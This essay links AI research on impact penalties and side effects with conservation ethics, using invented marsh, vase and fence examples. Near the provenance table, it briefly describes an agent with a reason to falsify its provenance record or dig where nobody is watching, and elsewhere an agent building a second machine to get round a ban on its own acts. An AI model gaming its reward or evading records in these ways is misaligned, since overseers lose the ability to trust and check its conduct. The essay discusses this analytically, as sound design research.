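# Designing AI objectives that value leaving things alone

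## Background: penalties for change and duties to leave nature alone

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. The objective usually describes a task and omits most of the world the agent acts in. Since the 1990s, some computer scientists have tried to write objectives that also penalize changes the task does not require. Conservationists want a similar restraint from people, and have argued for decades about why people should leave a forest or a marsh alone and what that requires when the place is already changing. Very little published work connects the two.

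### What a task reward leaves out

Most of the AI work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The *state* is a description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. The agent takes an *action*, which leads to the next state, and a *reward function* scores the step with a number. The available actions usually include the *no-op*, which is doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

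The standard example in the field is a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses it to explain why the robot will probably knock the vase over. Going around the vase takes slightly longer, and the reward function does not mention the vase, so the robot saves time and loses no reward by breaking it. Even a robot that predicted the breakage perfectly would have no reason to avoid it. An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of the world is in effect indifferent to the rest, and will accept major damage to it for a tiny advantage.

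Deducting points for breaking the vase protects only the vase. The robot could also short out a socket or gouge a wall, and no designer can list every such thing in advance. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment. Designers usually get the first part roughly right, since the task is the reason they built the agent. The second part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, and a general penalty on change is a crude substitute for it.

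Amodei and colleagues give a reason to penalise change in general, even though some changes are improvements. They argue that the present state of things may already reflect what people prefer, so an accidental disruption is more likely to hurt than to help. This is a good argument for offices and kitchens, but it is weaker for a marsh, which nobody arranged to suit people. Anyone who wants an agent to leave a marsh alone may need a different reason.

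A ban on all damage would be too strict. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the omelette requires breaking eggs. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible would spare the vase but also refuse to cook, however large the reward for cooking. The designer wants an agent that spends a few extra seconds avoiding the vase and still breaks the eggs. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that its task does not require, which includes the broken vase but not the broken eggs.

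### The general form of the penalty

The usual way to get both behaviours is to put a price on change:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline

The *baseline* is a state of the world that the agent compares with the actual state. The deviation is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. The *penalty weight*, λ, is the number of points of task reward subtracted for each unit of deviation.

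An invented example shows how the penalty weight λ affects what the agent does. Suppose the detour round the vase loses the agent 1 point, the omelette earns it 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as 2 units of deviation. With λ at 1, the penalty for each breakage is 2 points, so the agent goes round the vase but still breaks the eggs to make the omelette. With λ at 0.4, the penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.8 points, less than the detour loses, so the agent walks through it. With λ at 30, the penalty for breaking the eggs is 60 points, so the agent does nothing. Any value between 0.5 and 25 gives the wanted result in both cases. The formula doesn't distinguish the changes a task requires from other changes. It penalises breaking the eggs too, so the agent cooks only if the reward for the omelette outweighs that penalty.

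Lindner and colleagues separate three design choices in the formula. The first is the baseline, which might be the world as the agent found it or the world as it would be had the agent done nothing. The second is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between two states into a number. Well-known versions are based on which states the agent can still reach, or which other goals it could still achieve. The third is λ. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that side-effects researchers use the baseline as a point of comparison for measuring impact, not as a standard of how well an agent ought to perform.

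An older proposal used rules instead of a penalty. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave software agents two kinds of instruction. A "dont-disturb" instruction names a condition that the agent must never make false, even under a direct human order. For example, an agent told to free disk space must refuse if the only way is to delete valuable files that have no backup. A "restore" instruction lets the agent change something temporarily, but the agent should undo the change before it finishes, unless this conflicts with the user's order. For example, the agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, but should compress them again afterwards. Both kinds of instruction use the state of the world at the moment of the command as the reference point, so the agent does not have to clean up after anyone else. Such rules avoid the problem of choosing λ, but they bring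 back the problem of having to list each condition.

Researchers still use penalties for change. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies one to language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team.

### Low impact and low side effects

Researchers have used the same formula for two different aims. One is a *low-impact* agent, which changes little of anything, and the other is an agent with *low side effects*, which avoids the changes that people mind.

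Low impact began as a way to contain a very powerful AI. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, observe that a goal such as "filter spam" is harmless in a weak system, but a powerful one could satisfy it by shutting down the internet. Designers can add safety clauses to the goal, but they need more of them as the system becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose keeping the goal simple and penalising impact of every kind. They write the objective as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the impact and μ plays the same role as λ. They bound u but not R, so that no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact.

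To measure R, they suggest comparing the world with one in which nobody had ever turned the AI on, across millions or billions of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. Hardly anyone cares about Io's speed for its own sake, but an AI that could alter it would have acquired immense power, and the penalty is meant to stop the AI well before that point. If the scheme worked, designers could give a powerful system a badly chosen goal without causing much harm.

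*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) illustrates the aim of low-impact research with a problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. The problem is to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and do nothing else. Making the strawberries would require technology far beyond what people had when Yudkowsky posed the problem. Low-impact research focuses on the requirement to "do nothing else", which researchers hope will be easier to specify than the whole of human values.

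Low side effects is a more ordinary aim than low impact. Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes, because the concern is harm to other people's interests. The same events can therefore rank in opposite order under the two aims. If a cancer cure somehow altered Io's rotation, it would be an alarming failure of low impact, but nearly everyone would accept the side effect. Deleting the only copy of somebody's thesis is a tiny physical change but a bad side effect.

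Some also hope that pursuing the second aim could help prevent catastrophe. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna describes turning the Earth into paperclips as a side effect of making paperclips. On this view, work on side effects is a "minimalistic" form of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. It aims for an agent that avoids the worst outcomes, even if it doesn't do exactly what people want.

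Whether the aims can stay separate depends on whether anyone can measure impact without knowing what people care about. Much of the appeal of low impact was that it might make this knowledge unnecessary. Krakovna thinks a measure that is both useful and neutral about values is probably impossible, and mentions Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill might matter a good deal if the water is special, and only information about human preferences distinguishes the two cases. If that is right, a low-impact penalty has to draw on the study of human values. Krakovna still thinks it might help to keep the penalty as a separate term, because people could then inspect that part of the objective more easily.

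### A marsh with 100 nesting pairs

Unlike a vase, much of what conservationists want to protect changes on its own, and an example with such change shows what the vase example leaves out. Suppose an agency sends an agent to install water gauges in a protected marsh where 100 pairs of birds are nesting. Without the agent, the number of pairs would fall to 90 this season. The agent has three ways to do the job, and the slower ones earn less reward.

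| What the agent does | Nesting pairs left | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the short route | 80 | 50 |
| Takes the long route | 90 | 45 |
| Takes the long route and pumps in water | 100 | 40 |

With no penalty, the agent takes the short route because it scores 50, compared with 45 or 40 for the other options, and the score does not include the birds. The agent gains five points over the next-best option, and ten pairs of birds that would otherwise have stayed disappear.

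So far, this case matches the vase example. It differs once the birds count for something, because two behaviours could then be considered good. The agent can take the long route, which adds nothing to the losses, and accept the season's loss of ten pairs. Or it can use the pumps, which keeps every pair it found but means taking over the water supply of a wild place. A penalty for change could favour either, depending on whether its baseline is the 100 pairs the agent found or the 90 that would remain without it. Conservation ethics has terms for this disagreement.

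### Value, wilderness and the duty to stay out

A thing has *instrumental value* when it is useful for something else, as the marsh may be for holding back floods, cleaning water and pleasing birdwatchers. It has *intrinsic value* if it is also valuable for its own sake. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics* (Baum and Owe, 2023) lists the things whose intrinsic value environmental ethicists have debated, from sentient animals and living organisms to species, ecosystems and landscapes. An agent that replaced the marsh with a treatment plant, a flood barrier and a better bird reserve elsewhere might have done no wrong if the marsh had only instrumental value. If the marsh also had intrinsic value, something valuable would be lost even if every human user were content. The definition of low side effects refers to changes that people mind, so it does not obviously cover a loss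 that nobody minds.

In ordinary speech, *wilderness* is land without roads or buildings. The US Wilderness Act of 1964 uses a more exact term, "untrammeled", which in the law and in wilderness monitoring means free of deliberate human control or manipulation. The term describes how people treat a place, and only indirectly the place's condition. A fire or flood can transform a wilderness in a day without trammeling it, whereas pumps that kept the marsh's bird population at exactly 100 pairs would trammel the marsh even though the number of birds stayed constant.

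*Non-interference* is the corresponding duty not to manipulate, control or manage wild nature. It concerns conduct, so the number of birds at the end of the season is not enough to determine whether the agent has kept it. The duty counts against both the short route and the pumps, and on a strict reading it might count against the gauges too. It clearly resembles a penalty that compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but this resemblance is an interpretation. Ethicists framed the duty for people, who can be asked what they intended and can argue about whether a case is an exception.

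### How little connects the two fields

Most writing on AI and the environment does not address duties to leave nature alone. Much of it measures the energy and resources that AI systems consume, according to *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025). *Missing the Forest for the Algorithm*, an article for wilderness managers, discusses how AI will affect their planning, research and management. AI ethics has mostly ignored nature. A survey by Owe and Baum found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021).

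A few works come close to connecting impact penalties with duties to leave nature alone, but none fully does so. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that an approach based on interests or needs could overlook the intrinsic value of the environment. Baum and Owe want environmental ethicists and computer scientists to work together on aligning AI with the interests of nonhumans, but do not mention impact penalties. Korecki's *Biospheric AI* (2024) argues that AI should not harm the biosphere, and describes harm as a significant reduction in what the biosphere could still become. This closely resembles the deviation measures that count lost options, except that the options belong to the biosphere instead of the agent, though Korecki does not make the comparison. *HarvestBench* (2026) applies the side-effects idea to animals by testing whether language-model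 agents will spend fuel to avoid killing them when the task never mentions the harm.

The most direct link between penalties for change and duties to leave nature alone is a passage in Carlsmith's essay *On green* (March 2024). Carlsmith uses "green" for an outlook that respects nature and is wary of remaking it, and suggests that research on low-impact agents can be read as an attempt to formalise that outlook. Carlsmith also reports that Yudkowsky has largely given up on this research because such restraint does not come naturally to a very capable agent that also gets things done. Carlsmith takes seriously both the possibility that the outlook is too incoherent to formalise and the possibility that the problem is a style of philosophy that cannot capture what the outlook values.

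## What is valued: a condition, a process or a history

A designer who wants an agent to respect a marsh has to decide what about the marsh deserves respect. It might be a condition, such as clean water and 90 nesting pairs. It might be a process, in which rain, plants and birds keep shaping the place without anyone controlling them. Or it might be a history, the fact that the marsh formed without anyone building it. Wild places often have all three, so the people who love them seldom need to choose, but the designer does because each answer requires the agent to track different facts. Environmental philosophers have argued over these answers, but they were not writing about reward functions, so any translation of their views into one is an interpretation.

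In the philosopher G. E. Moore's strict sense, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature and not on its relations to anything else. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, argues that hardly any environmental value is intrinsic in this sense. In the 1970s Cape Barren geese were close to extinction, and protecting each breeding pair mattered enormously. Twenty years later the geese were sometimes a nuisance, and a pair with the same feathers and habits mattered much less. O'Neill, Holland and Light (2008), in *Environmental Values*, point out that a thing can still matter for its own sake because of a relation such as rarity. So an objective can't score a pair of birds on the birds' own features alone. The agent also needs to know how the species is doing elsewhere.

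### Healthy communities, spontaneous systems, living individuals

Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, wrote the best-known statement of what to preserve. His test, published in 1949, counts an action as right if it helps preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the community of living things in a place, and wrong if it damages them. Of the views in this debate, this one looks easiest to turn into a reward. A designer could list the species in the marsh, measure how much their numbers swing, and score the result, though scoring beauty might require a panel of judges. But such a reward depends only on the marsh's condition, so the agent should pump if pumping would keep 100 pairs and every other species in place.

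The main scientific objection is that ecosystems have no stable balance to preserve. An essay on the website OpenMind argues that nobody has confirmed any clear sense in which ecosystems move towards equilibrium, and that after dozens of counterexamples ecologists have dropped the view that diversity produces stability. "Integrity" is also hard to define. Experts have defined it through thermodynamics, feeding relations and several other frameworks, some of them incompatible. A 1987 protocol on water quality in the Great Lakes used lake trout as an indicator of the desired condition, but a lake's integrity involves more than the presence of trout. An agent rewarded for trout could stock the lake from a hatchery and neglect everything else.

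This objection rules out a reward for returning to equilibrium. It doesn't show that all conditions of a marsh are equally good, and the OpenMind essay accepts that case studies can help with particular ecological problems. A designer can still choose which species to count in a particular marsh, but that choice will be a human judgement that ecology won't supply.

Holmes Rolston III, another environmental philosopher, faces the same objection when he calls homeostasis, a system's tendency to keep itself steady, the paramount law of ecology. But he avoids it when he traces the value of organisms to their "genuine autonomy" as spontaneous natural systems. *Artefacts and Functions* (Katz, 1993) quotes this passage and extends the idea to whole ecosystems. On this view, the marsh matters because it runs itself, so a fall from 100 pairs to 90 needs no correction if weather, plants and predators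 caused it. The objective would have to track the cause of each change, such as whether rain or a pump raised the water. A bird count doesn't show this, but an agency that owns the pumps could get the information from their operating log.

In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Paul Taylor (1981) locates value in individuals. He models his theory on respect for persons and holds that every organism has inherent worth. A tree has a good of its own even if it feels nothing, so a bulldozer that crushes its roots harms it. According to lecture notes on *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature"*, species, ecosystems and machines have no good of their own in this theory, and therefore no inherent worth.

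For Taylor, 90 pairs means 180 birds that each count separately, along with every reed, frog and mosquito. If ten pairs die and ten others take over their nests, the number of pairs stays the same, but the loss of each of the twenty birds still matters. No agent could track the good of every organism. Doing so also wouldn't settle what to do when a heron eats a frog, since all organisms have equal worth, and the OpenMind essay objects that theories of this kind have no way to resolve conflicts. Taylor's rule of non-interference is more manageable. The argument also doesn't show that an organism with a good of its own has a claim on anyone. As O'Neill and colleagues observe, a farmer may know exactly what is good for weeds and have no reason to provide it.

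### Why a perfect copy might be worth less

Suppose someone destroys a marsh and then rebuilds it with the same species, in the same numbers and equally good health. By Leopold's test, nothing would be missing. Taylor would count the harm to the animals that died, but the new ones would have the same worth as the old. Robert Elliot thought the rebuilt marsh would still lack something.

*Faking Nature* (Elliot, 1982) begins with a company that wants to mine sand dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. The company promises to restore the dunes afterwards and says any loss of value will therefore be temporary. Elliot calls this claim the "restoration thesis". The thesis already had political influence. Australia's deputy prime minister had suggested that sand mining on Fraser Island could resume once the public knew more about reclamation. In the United States, engineers had moved about two kilometres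 of creek to make way for a highway and rebuilt it with boulders, bends and log structures for fish.

Elliot grants, for the sake of argument, that restoration could be perfect. If the dunes were valuable only for the things in them, such as rare species or striking rocks, the company would be right. An opponent needs a source of value that engineers cannot replicate, and Elliot proposes origin. A council that has to lay sewer pipes under a fragile sculpture might promise the owner an exact replica, but few owners would accept it as full compensation. Someone who was promised a Vermeer will be disappointed by a perfect copy of a lost one. A delicate bone carving loses its appeal when its owner learns that a person was killed to supply the bone. In each case, the object's history affects its value even though its physical properties stay the same. Wild land has a history that human activity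 did not shape, so restored land can match it in every other respect and still have less value.

Elliot then imagines John, who loves wilderness. In the first case, a captor connects John to a machine that produces the experience of hiking through a forest. In the second, John walks happily among plastic trees. In the third, he visits a former strip mine where the original tree and animal species have returned, and believes the forest is untouched. Elliot thinks John is cheated in all three cases, though by far the least in the third. John wants something to be true of the world, and he can lose that without noticing.

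Elliot treats naturalness, meaning roughly freedom from modification by human activity, as a matter of degree and only one source of value. Elliot accepts that disease is natural and bad, that turning barren land into something richer may be good, and that other considerations may justify a mine.

Even so, the examples show convincingly that history can affect value, but not that human involvement lowers it. The carving is spoiled by a murder, and the copy disappoints because the wrong person painted it. *History and Value*, an essay on the Extinct blog, similarly accepts that history matters but doubts Elliot's account of how. Elliot also describes admiring a stand of mountain ash, then valuing it less after learning that people had planted it following a fire. Many people would share this reaction, but that doesn't show whether it is correct.

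Valuing an unbroken history also requires deciding which histories count as unbroken. Drawing park boundaries is a deliberate human act too, but Elliot replies that it preserves the land's "causal continuity with the past", whereas restoration interrupts it. O'Neill and colleagues object that bulldozing and replanting also form a causal chain from past to present, so Elliot must mean continuity of the right kind. It is unclear whether removing feral animals preserves that continuity or repairs it. Creating a reserve can also break a history, as when the San people were shut out of ancestral land in the Kalahari. In Spain's Sierra Nevada, park rules stopped a villager named Miguel from continuing some traditional activities. He pointed to a wall he had made from local stone and called it nature and the park artificial.

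### Restored land as an artefact

Eric Katz's objection to restoration is harsher. In *The Big Lie* (1992), he compares it to putting furniture over a stain in the carpet. For Katz, an artefact exists because somebody had a purpose for it, while natural things have no purpose. Nobody designed the mountain lion to regulate deer. He therefore considers a managed forest an artefact, even if its managers only wanted to copy a natural one and it grows in the same way, and he rejects sustainable forestry on these grounds. His moral argument starts from Kant's principle that we must never treat persons merely as means. Katz extends this principle to natural systems because they too are independent of our designs, and concludes that managing them is a form of domination.

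O'Neill and colleagues doubt that autonomy means the same thing for a forest as for a person. Thwarting a person's plans matters to that person, but it is hard to see how felling a stand of trees could matter to the stand.

Elliot's and Katz's criteria would also give different objectives, because they treat accidents differently. If the agent's boat leaks oil into the marsh, the marsh is less natural by Elliot's definition, because human activity has modified it. But the leak serves nobody's purpose, so by Katz's definition it doesn't turn the marsh into an artefact. O'Neill and colleagues raise the same difficulty about global warming, which results from many deliberate acts, though none of them was meant to cause it. An agent that tracked only design would avoid the pumps but ignore the oil, and it would ignore most other side effects too, because they are also unintended.

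Robert Goodin, a political theorist, also values products of natural processes for "their very naturalness", but he explains this value by what people need. Malnes (1993), in a review of Goodin's *Green Political Theory* (1992), takes the idea to be that people want to see their lives set in a larger context, and that nature provides one because its forces operate independently of them. Malnes asks why human history, which is also vast and uncoordinated, could not provide such a context, and suspects that few people outside the green movement want one as independent of themselves as possible. Still, Goodin's version is easier to put into an objective because it allows for degrees. Goodin thinks that people in traditional English villages live more within such a context than people in Los Angeles, though neither place is wild. On that reasoning, a rebuilt marsh might regain some value as its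 water and birds became less subject to human control.

### What defenders of restoration reply

Andrew Light accepts Elliot and Katz's distinction between nature and artefacts but denies that it makes restoration wrong. In *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, Light (2009) separates malicious restoration, which someone offers in advance as an excuse for damage, from benevolent restoration, which repairs damage already done. The mining company's promise is malicious, and the comparison with forgery fits it. Benevolent restoration is more like repairing a damaged painting.

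Katz has conceded some of this. *Ethics and Ecological Restoration* (Light 2006) quotes him as saying in 2002 that remediation is better than leaving a blighted landscape as it is. Light thinks this concession should cover most restoration, since people rarely restore land that nobody has damaged. Katz still warns that a general policy of restoration could make people feel omnipotent and lead them to destroy more because they expect to be able to repair the damage.

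Light also argues that restoration changes the people who do it. At its height, the Chicago Wilderness project attracted 2,500 to 3,000 volunteers a year to help restore 17,000 acres of oak savannah. The 306 volunteers in one study got the most satisfaction from taking meaningful action and from their fascination with nature. Light infers that volunteers learn to look after land, partly because they discover how hard it is to repair. Light admits that the data are limited, and the evidence is weak because people who volunteer for such work probably cared about nature already.

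Others answer the charge of domination directly. *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration* (King 2019) describes restoration as a possible collaboration with other species. Ladkin's conditions for it are that people should work alongside nature, aim at healthy and diverse land, commit to learning from it, and take account of the land's own "projects". An AI agent that rebuilt a marsh by itself might produce an excellent marsh and still provide nothing Light values. An objective based on Light's argument would have to track who did the work and what the work did for them.

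### Keeping a thing because it exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping existing things that have value, whether or not they are natural, even when something of greater value could replace them. Someone who destroys a fine statue without regret to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty. Cohen thinks we should value the statue itself, and not only the amount of value in it.

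Ordinary reward maximisation makes the trade that Cohen objects to. If the present marsh scores 90 and a replacement would score 91 after subtracting the harm and expense of the change, the agent replaces it. To follow Cohen, the objective would have to refer to this particular marsh, and the agent would have to check that it still exists, which is difficult when its water and birds are always changing. Other philosophers explain Cohen's intuition differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the pain of severing attachments, but this explanation would give little protection to a marsh that nobody knows.

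*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) raises an awkward case for Cohen. Suppose that scholars have a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, interesting in its own right, and could exchange it for the lost original. Cohen's principle gives them a reason to keep the fake, because the fake exists, and no reason to recover the original. Similarly, the principle would protect the original marsh until the bulldozers arrive and then protect the replacement once it is built. Nebel prefers to reserve this protection for valuable things whose lives can go well or badly, which would more obviously include the birds than the marsh.

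All such views can be accused of status quo bias, the habit of preferring how things are just because they are that way. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Anyone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would also be bad, needs to explain why the present level can't be improved. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

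A warden might object both to reducing the number of pairs on the marsh from 90 to 80 and to raising it to 100. If the warden cares about the marsh's condition, it is hard to say what makes 90 the best number. A warden who cares about process doesn't need 90 to be special, and objects to both changes because somebody would be imposing them. This warden would have no complaint if a storm reduced the number to 80.

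The answer still needs a defence, because one can ask why the absence of control is good. John Stuart Mill thought that draining a "pestilential marsh" was no more objectionable than putting up an umbrella, and listed the cruelties that nature inflicts every day. O'Neill and colleagues reply that harmful natural events don't make naturalness worthless, just as harm done by honest people doesn't make honesty worthless. This reply shows that naturalness could have value, but not that it does. Cohen accepts the bias and defends it, but only for things that have value, so this defence gives no reason to preserve a polluted ditch.

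### Two marshes with the same score

Suppose two marshes each have 90 nesting pairs, the same plants and the same water level. Nobody has ever touched the first, but a company bulldozed the second, dug out the minerals and rebuilt it so well that the agent's descriptions of the two are identical. In reinforcement learning terms, they are in the same state, s. A state-based reward function R assigns one number to each state, so both marshes receive R(s). Changing the function's weights cannot make it value one marsh above the other, because any change applies to both.

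An impact penalty can have the same gap. If an agent bulldozed the marsh and rebuilt it with 90 pairs, and the marsh would have had 90 pairs anyway, the final deviation from that baseline is zero. Rebuilding to return to the baseline is a case of offsetting. Penalising irreversible changes doesn't help either, since the agent has reversed every change included in the state description.

Bulldozing the marsh does lower the agent's score until the birds return. In an invented example, the agent earns one point per nesting pair per season for ten seasons. An untouched marsh keeps 90 pairs throughout and earns the agent 900 points. If the agent digs up the marsh at the start, there are 0 pairs in the first season, 30 in the second, 60 in the third and 90 in each of the remaining seven, for a total of 720 points. The agent loses 180 points, so it digs if the minerals are worth 200. This illustrates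 the restoration thesis, in which the loss is temporary and a large enough gain makes up for it.

Adding some history to the state fixes this. The variable p is 1 until somebody digs up and rebuilds the marsh, and permanently 0 after that. It records the marsh's *provenance*, the history of how it came to be as it is. The reward for each season becomes the number of pairs plus 10p.

| Points over ten seasons | Left alone | Dug up and rebuilt |
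|---|---|---|
| Nesting pairs | 900 | 720 |
| Minerals | 0 | 200 |
| **Total without provenance** | **900** | **920** |
| Provenance | 100 | 0 |
| **Total with provenance** | **1,000** | **920** |

The agent now leaves the marsh alone. Computer scientists call a reward that depends on the past *non-Markovian*, and they usually handle one by adding the relevant past to the state. This always works in principle, since a designer could add the whole past. Sass's consequentialist does much the same by counting historical significance as value. State-based rewards are therefore compatible with the argument from origin, which shows that the usual description of a state leaves out something that may matter.

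Adding it takes a lot of work. Somebody has to find out what p is, which may not be evident from the marsh itself. Real restorations leave traces, and Elliot thinks a trained observer can often tell regrowth from forest nobody has logged, but learning to do so takes time. For older disturbances, the agent would need maps, photographs or soil samples. Somebody also has to decide what sets p to 0, which raises the cases of the feral animals and Miguel's wall again.

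The record must also be hard to falsify. Elliot says that if a thief secretly swaps a Vermeer for a perfect copy, the owner has lost something of value without knowing it. But an agent's reward depends on the record, which stays at 1 if nobody reports the digging. An agent that can edit the record, or dig where nobody is looking, has a reason to do so. People outside the agent's control would have to keep the record, using their own evidence, such as satellite images.

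The worst problem appears after the first violation. Light asks what reason Elliot could give against tearing down the replanted ash forest and planting it again, since the forest has already lost its original value. The provenance record has the same defect. With p at 0, leaving the rebuilt marsh alone for another ten seasons earns 900 points, while digging it up again earns 920, so the agent will dig every time the minerals are worth 200. Cohen's principle does better because the rebuilt marsh is now an existing thing of value.

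A graded record would help, and it would fit Elliot's view that naturalness comes in degrees. The designer could split the marsh into 100 plots and keep a separate record for each, so that an agent that spoiled one would still have a reason to spare the other 99. But 100 yes-or-no records can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, far too many for an agent that has to learn about each combination separately. Each plot would also lose its protection after its first disturbance.

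Alternatively, the reward could count the diggings and subtract 10 points per season for each. In the example, a second digging would then be as unprofitable as the first. But after ten diggings, a marsh with 90 pairs would score minus 10 points per season. If the deduction applied only while the marsh existed, the agent would score higher by destroying it. The deduction therefore has to continue for each digging whatever happens to the marsh, which makes it a rule about what the agent may do rather than a measure of the marsh's worth.

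### The dire wolf that came back

In April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large canid that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had studied DNA from fossils, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and used dogs as surrogate mothers for three pups. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, defended the name by saying that the animals looked like dire wolves.

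The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) disagreed. They said that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for dire wolves under the IUCN's 2016 guidelines. In those guidelines, a "proxy" is a substitute that represents an extinct species in some respect, such as its appearance, behaviour or ecological role, so even a successful proxy does not bring the species back.

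The dire wolf case is an imperfect test of the argument from origin. A grey wolf with 20 edits differs from a dire wolf in its present condition, so we can reject the claim that it is a dire wolf without mentioning its history. An objective that counted any large white wolf as a dire wolf would just have a bad measure, much as John was wrong about the plastic trees.

Origin would matter on its own only if a laboratory reproduced the whole genome and raised a pack that lived as dire wolves once did. Taylor's theory would give reason to respect each animal, since each would have a good of its own. Katz would exclude them from environmental ethics, because he classes biologically engineered species, along with domestic animals and forest plantations, as "living artefacts". Elliot's argument implies that the pack could have considerable value, though less than a pack with an unbroken line of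 descent. Cohen's principle protects only what exists, so it gives no reason to create the pack but would protect the animals once they were alive.

The restoration thesis also reappeared in relation to species when Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, welcomed the announcement and presented de-extinction as a possible foundation for conservation. If an agent were rewarded for the number of living species and had access to a laboratory that could recreate them, an extinction would reduce its reward only until the replacement was born.

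## Whether the agent must only restrain itself or also stop others

If an objective deducts points for each act of digging, the designer still has to specify whose digging counts. Suppose a farmer plans to drain a corner of the marsh. An agent that loses points whenever anyone digs has a reason to stop the farmer, but an agent that loses points only for its own digging does not. A designer who pictures the agent alone in the marsh might not notice the difference, because the two agents would behave alike with nobody else around.

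Here, a *guardian* is an agent that tries to minimise interference by anyone, while a *restrained agent* avoids only its own interference.

### One fence against five intrusions

Suppose that walkers will disturb the nests in a marsh five times this season. The agent can keep them all out by building a fence, but driving posts through the reeds also counts as one interference. If the penalty is one point per interference, the guardian loses five points by doing nothing and one by building, so it builds. The restrained agent loses nothing by doing nothing and one point by building, so it leaves the marsh unfenced. Raising the penalty doesn't change either choice. At ten points per interference, the guardian loses 50 points by doing nothing and 10 by building, while the restrained agent still loses nothing by doing nothing and 10 by building.

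Philosophers call the guardian's objective *agent-neutral* and the restrained agent's objective *agent-relative*. *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (Hammerton 2017) credits Thomas Nagel with drawing the distinction in 1970 and Derek Parfit with coining the terms in 1979. In Parfit's version, an agent-neutral rule gives everyone the same ultimate aim, and an agent-relative rule gives different people different aims. "Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people" is neutral, while "Each agent must not kill innocent people" is relative because it tells each agent to see to its own conduct. Similarly, if parents must care for their own children, they have to stay home with a sick child. If they must ensure that parents in general care for their children, they might leave the child to teach a parenting class.

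An agent that must restrain only itself may still have to choose between interfering once now and interfering several times later. Suppose its water gauges will silt up every season for five seasons, and it has to wade through the nests to clear them. Cutting one channel now would keep the gauges clear. All the interference in this case is the agent's own. If the penalty applies to its lifetime total, the agent cuts the channel, but if the rule concerns only what it is doing at the moment, it refuses to cut and then wades in five times. Hammerton calls this second kind of rule *moment-relative*.

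| What the objective counts | One fence, or five intrusions by walkers | One channel, or five clearings by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interference by anyone, at any time | Builds the fence | Cuts the channel |
| The agent's own interference, at any time | Does not build | Cuts the channel |
| The agent's own interference, at this moment | Does not build | Does not cut |

A reinforcement learning agent with a penalty on its own acts normally behaves as in the middle row, because it adds up rewards over time. Designers often reduce the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the five later clearings count as about 3.7 interferences, so the agent still cuts the channel. With γ at 0.5, they count as 0.97, just under one, so it doesn't. But an agent with such a low γ also neglects the later part of its task, and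 it would still cut the channel if the gauges needed clearing twice a season.

A designer who wants the behaviour in the bottom row could instead remove "cut a channel" from the available actions. Removing "clear the gauges" as well would resolve the puzzle, because an agent that can't interfere later doesn't need to prevent itself from doing so. The puzzle remains only for an agent that expects to break its own rule, perhaps because the next version of its software won't include that rule.

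The designer can also make the agent a guardian or a restrained agent without intending to. For instance, penalizing differences from the marsh's starting state creates an interference incentive, which is a reason for the agent to stop changes it did not cause. A ban on the agent's own acts is weak if the agent can build a second machine to put up the fence.

### Taylor's four rules

Paul Taylor's rules are against a guardian that prevents as many deaths as it can, even though his view that every frog and reed has inherent worth might seem to support one. Evans (2005), in *With Respect for Nature*, sets out four of these rules: non-maleficence, non-interference, fidelity and restitutive justice.

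Taylor uses a falcon to explain the duty of non-maleficence, which forbids harming organisms. When a wild falcon kills a mouse, something bad has happened, but nobody has done wrong, because a falcon is not a moral agent. If a falconer directs a trained falcon to kill the mouse, the falconer has done wrong. An objective that counted dead mice would treat the two cases alike, so Taylor's duty has to attach to the one who acts. By the same reasoning, an agency that sends a machine into a marsh is in the falconer's position, even if the machine, like the falcon, is not a moral agent.

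The rule of non-interference applies to help as well as harm. Taylor holds that respect for nature forbids rescuing a wild animal, however much someone wants to, because "nothing goes wrong in nature" as long as people stay out.

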